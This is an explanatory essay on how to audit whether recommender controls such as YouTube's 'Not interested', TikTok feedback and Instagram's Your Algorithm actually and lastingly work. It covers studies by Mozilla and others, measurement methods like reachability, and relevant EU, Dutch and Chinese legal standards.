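A partial return is also harder to detect than the initial drop. A tester needs about 130 videos from each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,600 to detect the difference between 12% and 9%. At 100 videos a day per account, the larger sample takes a week's viewing from three pairs of accounts, and probably more, because videos from the same feed are not independent.

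### What audits of YouTube found

The largest independent test of such controls came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in 2022. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes how volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. The study ran for almost seven months and analysed data from 22,722 people, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

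Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports the share of bad recommendations that each YouTube control prevented. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

A year later, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reported a test that used 140 automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried one method of getting rid of the topic up to 40 times. The two studies got very different results for some of the same controls:

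| YouTube control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |

The automated accounts did almost nothing except reject the topic repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers might press the button once and then watch something similar, which could lead YouTube to recommend more of it. Mozilla also included the recommendations beside a playing video. Its volunteers' feedback had less effect there, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there from any method. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly therefore seems able to clear a topic from a homepage, but a single press in ordinary use achieves much less.

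Liu and colleagues' results also show why a test needs a control group. Among accounts that only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share rose by 32% on average. At the end, the topic filled 34% of their homepages, compared with 3.5% for accounts that had pressed "Not interested". But the researchers took their final measurement right after the last press, so they couldn't tell how long the effect would last.

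Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later. The effect of the buttons did not change significantly over time. Bad recommendations became rarer, but this also happened in the control group, perhaps because YouTube's estimate of an interest fades when the user stops watching videos about it. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have attributed that decline to the buttons.

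This seems to contradict what some volunteers said. One told Mozilla that "Eventually it always comes back." Mozilla also published the history of a user who removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and who was still getting similar medical stories three months later. But a control that prevents only 29% of bad recommendations from the start will keep letting unwanted videos through even if its effect never fades. An average over thousands of people could also hide a few whose corrections wore off.

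Mozilla's percentages are relative reductions in the share of bad pairs among those checked, most of which its model had selected. Tubefilter (2022) reports that 39% of checked pairs were bad in the control group, compared with 22% in the group using "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla estimated that only about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group, checked or not, were bad.

According to Gizmodo, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. For most of these buttons, Mozilla had therefore tested what users might expect rather than what YouTube promised. "Don't recommend channel" is an exception, because YouTube made a precise promise in naming it. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with about 0.1% among people whose button sent that instruction.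 This is a 75% reduction, but users would expect 100%. Some people may have gone back to the channel through search, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

### TikTok and the return of a rejected topic

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came closer to testing whether a correction lasts. They recorded the data that TikTok's app sent while one account watched videos, then replayed it from new accounts. When they checked, the new accounts' feeds contained about as many videos on the topic as the original's, so the researchers could treat accounts with the same history differently.

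The study covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. An account first watched videos on the topic until the topic filled roughly 40% of its feed. Copies of the account then saw 200 more videos, and either skipped the ones on the topic or marked them "Not interested". In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that marked videos "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for an account with no interest in cooking.

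Over the next 200 videos, some accounts resumed watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the topic became significantly more common for the account that resumed watching.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

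Pressing the button gave more protection than skipping, but new behaviour overrode it in a third of the runs. That may be acceptable for a mild preference, but if someone pressed the button because she is trying to stop gambling, a single evening's lapse could bring the topic back.

The audit counted videos rather than days, and 400 videos may be only a few days' use for some people. It also had no account that stopped pressing the button but kept skipping the topic, which is what many users would do after making a correction. With only 200 videos per account, it could easily have missed a small relapse.

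Results like these can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the automated accounts behaved also changed the results. Data obtained from TikTok suggested that the recommender may have ignored the accounts' explicit actions in some tests. A tester who doesn't check for this may conclude that a button has no effect, when the platform ignored the press only because it came from an automated account.

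### Meta's tests of its own controls

In October 2026, Meta's engineers described the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026). They report that the system stores the interests a user removes separately from the ones it infers, and that the user's choice takes precedence until she changes it. Instagram's public announcement had left this open.

A topic can still appear in a user's feed, though, even if its removal remains stored. Guo and colleagues report that lowering the rank of similar content makes a removed interest reappear less often, which implies that it sometimes still does. An auditor therefore needs to check both the user's profile and the user's feed.

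Meta measures the share of user-added interests that receive at least one matching video later the same day. It randomly switched off parts of the system for some users to see which ones mattered. Switching off the search for matching videos lowered this share by 13.7 percentage points, the largest drop. A same-day test works for additions because one basketball video is enough to show that a request for basketball had some effect. Removals need a longer test because a day without diet videos could be luck.

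Meta also uses a separate model to judge whether each delivered video matches the interest, and this model analyses the video itself instead of relying on the caption. An outside tester could easily make the mistake of grading videos with the same model that selects them, which would repeat its errors. If that model failed to recognise a diet video, the video would stay in the feed and the test would wrongly show that all diet videos had been removed.

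### Google's measure of responsiveness

*Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that selects candidates for one of Google's short-form feeds. A simulated user went through 49 items, and the researchers split the simulation in two at the 50th. The user spent a long time on that item in both versions, but in one she also pressed "dislike". The researchers then compared how many of the next recommendations came from the same creator or the same group of similar items. For example, if 20% of recommendations came from these sources without the dislike and 8% with it, the dislike would have reduced such recommendations by 60%.

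A model with no information about dislikes didn't respond to them. Adding dislikes to its input reduced similar recommendations by about 23%. Also training the model to avoid disliked items brought the reduction to 61% when similarity was measured by content and 64% when it was measured by creator. This training penalised the model by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gave to recommending an item the user had disliked. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01.

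This supports the earlier point that a sequence model may make little use of a "not interested" press in its input. But the method measures only the next set of recommendations, so it would give the same score to a correction that lasts a year and one that disappears after ten more videos. Google could extend the method by letting both versions of the simulated user continue for several weeks.

### Reachability

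Other researchers ask whether anything a user does could change what she gets. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, define an item's reachability as the highest probability of recommendation that a user can achieve with the actions open to her:

ρ*(u, i) = max over a of P(the system recommends i to u after action a)

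Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is an action, such as changing a set of past ratings. The lift is ρ* divided by the probability when the user takes no special action, and it measures how much influence the user has.

Suppose a recommender shows its top choice 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the ten other items. A documentary that isn't the top choice then has a 0.01 probability of being shown. If some set of ratings from the user would put it first, its reachability is 0.9, and its lift, which is reachability divided by the starting probability, is 90. If no set of ratings would, its reachability is 0.01 and its lift is 1, which means the user can't make the documentary more likely to appear by changing her ratings.

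To test a correction, an auditor can look for the lowest achievable probability instead of the highest. In this example it is 0.01 for every item, because the random choices ignore her ratings. She can't get rid of a diet video entirely unless the system lets her remove it from the pool.

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extend the measure to several rounds. Their future version measures how much a user could change what she sees by rating the next few recommendations differently. Their past version measures how her current recommendations would differ if she had rated earlier ones differently. If she sees only cat videos, the past version can show whether different ratings would have prevented this, and the future version can show whether she can still get other recommendations by changing her ratings.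 They also measure how much one user's ratings can change another's recommendations, which matters because other people's behaviour could undo a correction.

Reachability gives the best case, so a high value doesn't mean a real person would find the right actions. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users try to steer recommenders towards chosen items using only their choices. After 200 rounds, the best method uncovered only about 55% of the target items. After 20 rounds on film data, it found 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the film noir. The experiment tested finding items rather than avoiding them, but it suggests that clicking is a slow and unreliable way to give a recommender instructions.

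### What PTIME's developers learned about evaluation

Simulated users and automated accounts make tests repeatable, but PTIME's developers came to regret relying on controlled tests. Yorke-Smith explains that CALO's experiments measured how much learning improved the system's performance in a setting meant to imitate a period of real use. The team later thought it had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. An assistant can get better at predicting which schedule a test subject will pick, yet a busy person still might not trust it with her calendar.

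One of the team's six lessons is that testing a whole system can mislead people about one of its components, and vice versa. For example, Google's new training cut similar recommendations by more than 60% in a simulation of one component. In the live product, where later stages already handled some negative feedback, it reduced the rate of dislikes on the homepage by 2.44%. The two figures measure different things, but reporting only the first would make users expect too much.

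The team also concluded that systems that adapt to their users need their own evaluation methods. A short test can be enough for an ordinary calendar, which behaves the same way on day 30 as on day one. But because PTIME changed with every choice its user made, a test on the first day couldn't show how it would behave a month later.

Field tests are necessary when a laboratory can't reproduce what affects people's behaviour, but they require much more development work because the software has to be reliable enough for daily use and easy to adopt. It makes sense to test a correction first with matched accounts, to establish what the control can do, and then with volunteers, to find out what it does for people who forget about it, share a device or occasionally watch what they asked not to see.

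### Legal standards an audit can apply

A test result shows a breach of the law only if some rule required a different result. In Europe, most of the relevant rules come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Trattner distinguishes its binding duties from guidance and from plans for new law:

| Text | Status in November 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | In force | Platforms must explain their recommenders' main parameters and how users can influence them. If there are several ways to order content, users must be able to choose and change the option directly. |
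| DSA, Article 38 | In force for the largest platforms and search engines | Each recommender must have at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. |
| European Commission guidelines on protecting minors (2025) | Voluntary, but they inform assessments of whether platforms meet their DSA duties to minors | Feedback should have swift, direct and lasting effects, and users should be able to reset a feed completely and permanently. |
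| Digital Fairness Act | In preparation | The work covers unfair personalisation, but there are no duties yet. |

The guidelines are the only text in the table that says feedback should last, and they concern minors. For adults, an auditor could still use Article 27 by comparing a platform's explanation with test results. If a platform lists "Not interested" as a way to influence recommendations and the button has no measurable effect, the explanation is arguably inaccurate.

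In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they move to another section or reopen the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case. The ruling was preliminary and Meta said it would appeal, so an auditor should check whether the order still stands before relying on it. The case also concerned the choice of a whole feed, not the removal of one topic.

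China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, deal more directly with what a system has inferred. Providers must let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses for recommendations. An auditor can easily check whether a delete button exists. But the rule doesn't say how long a deleted tag must stay deleted, so it is unclear whether a system may infer the same tag again from the user's later behaviour.

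Platforms often don't say how long the effect of a control should last, either. Meta's "Show less", for example, has no stated end date, so if an auditor found that diet videos were back at 9% of a user's feed in week four, they still couldn't say that Meta had broken a promise.
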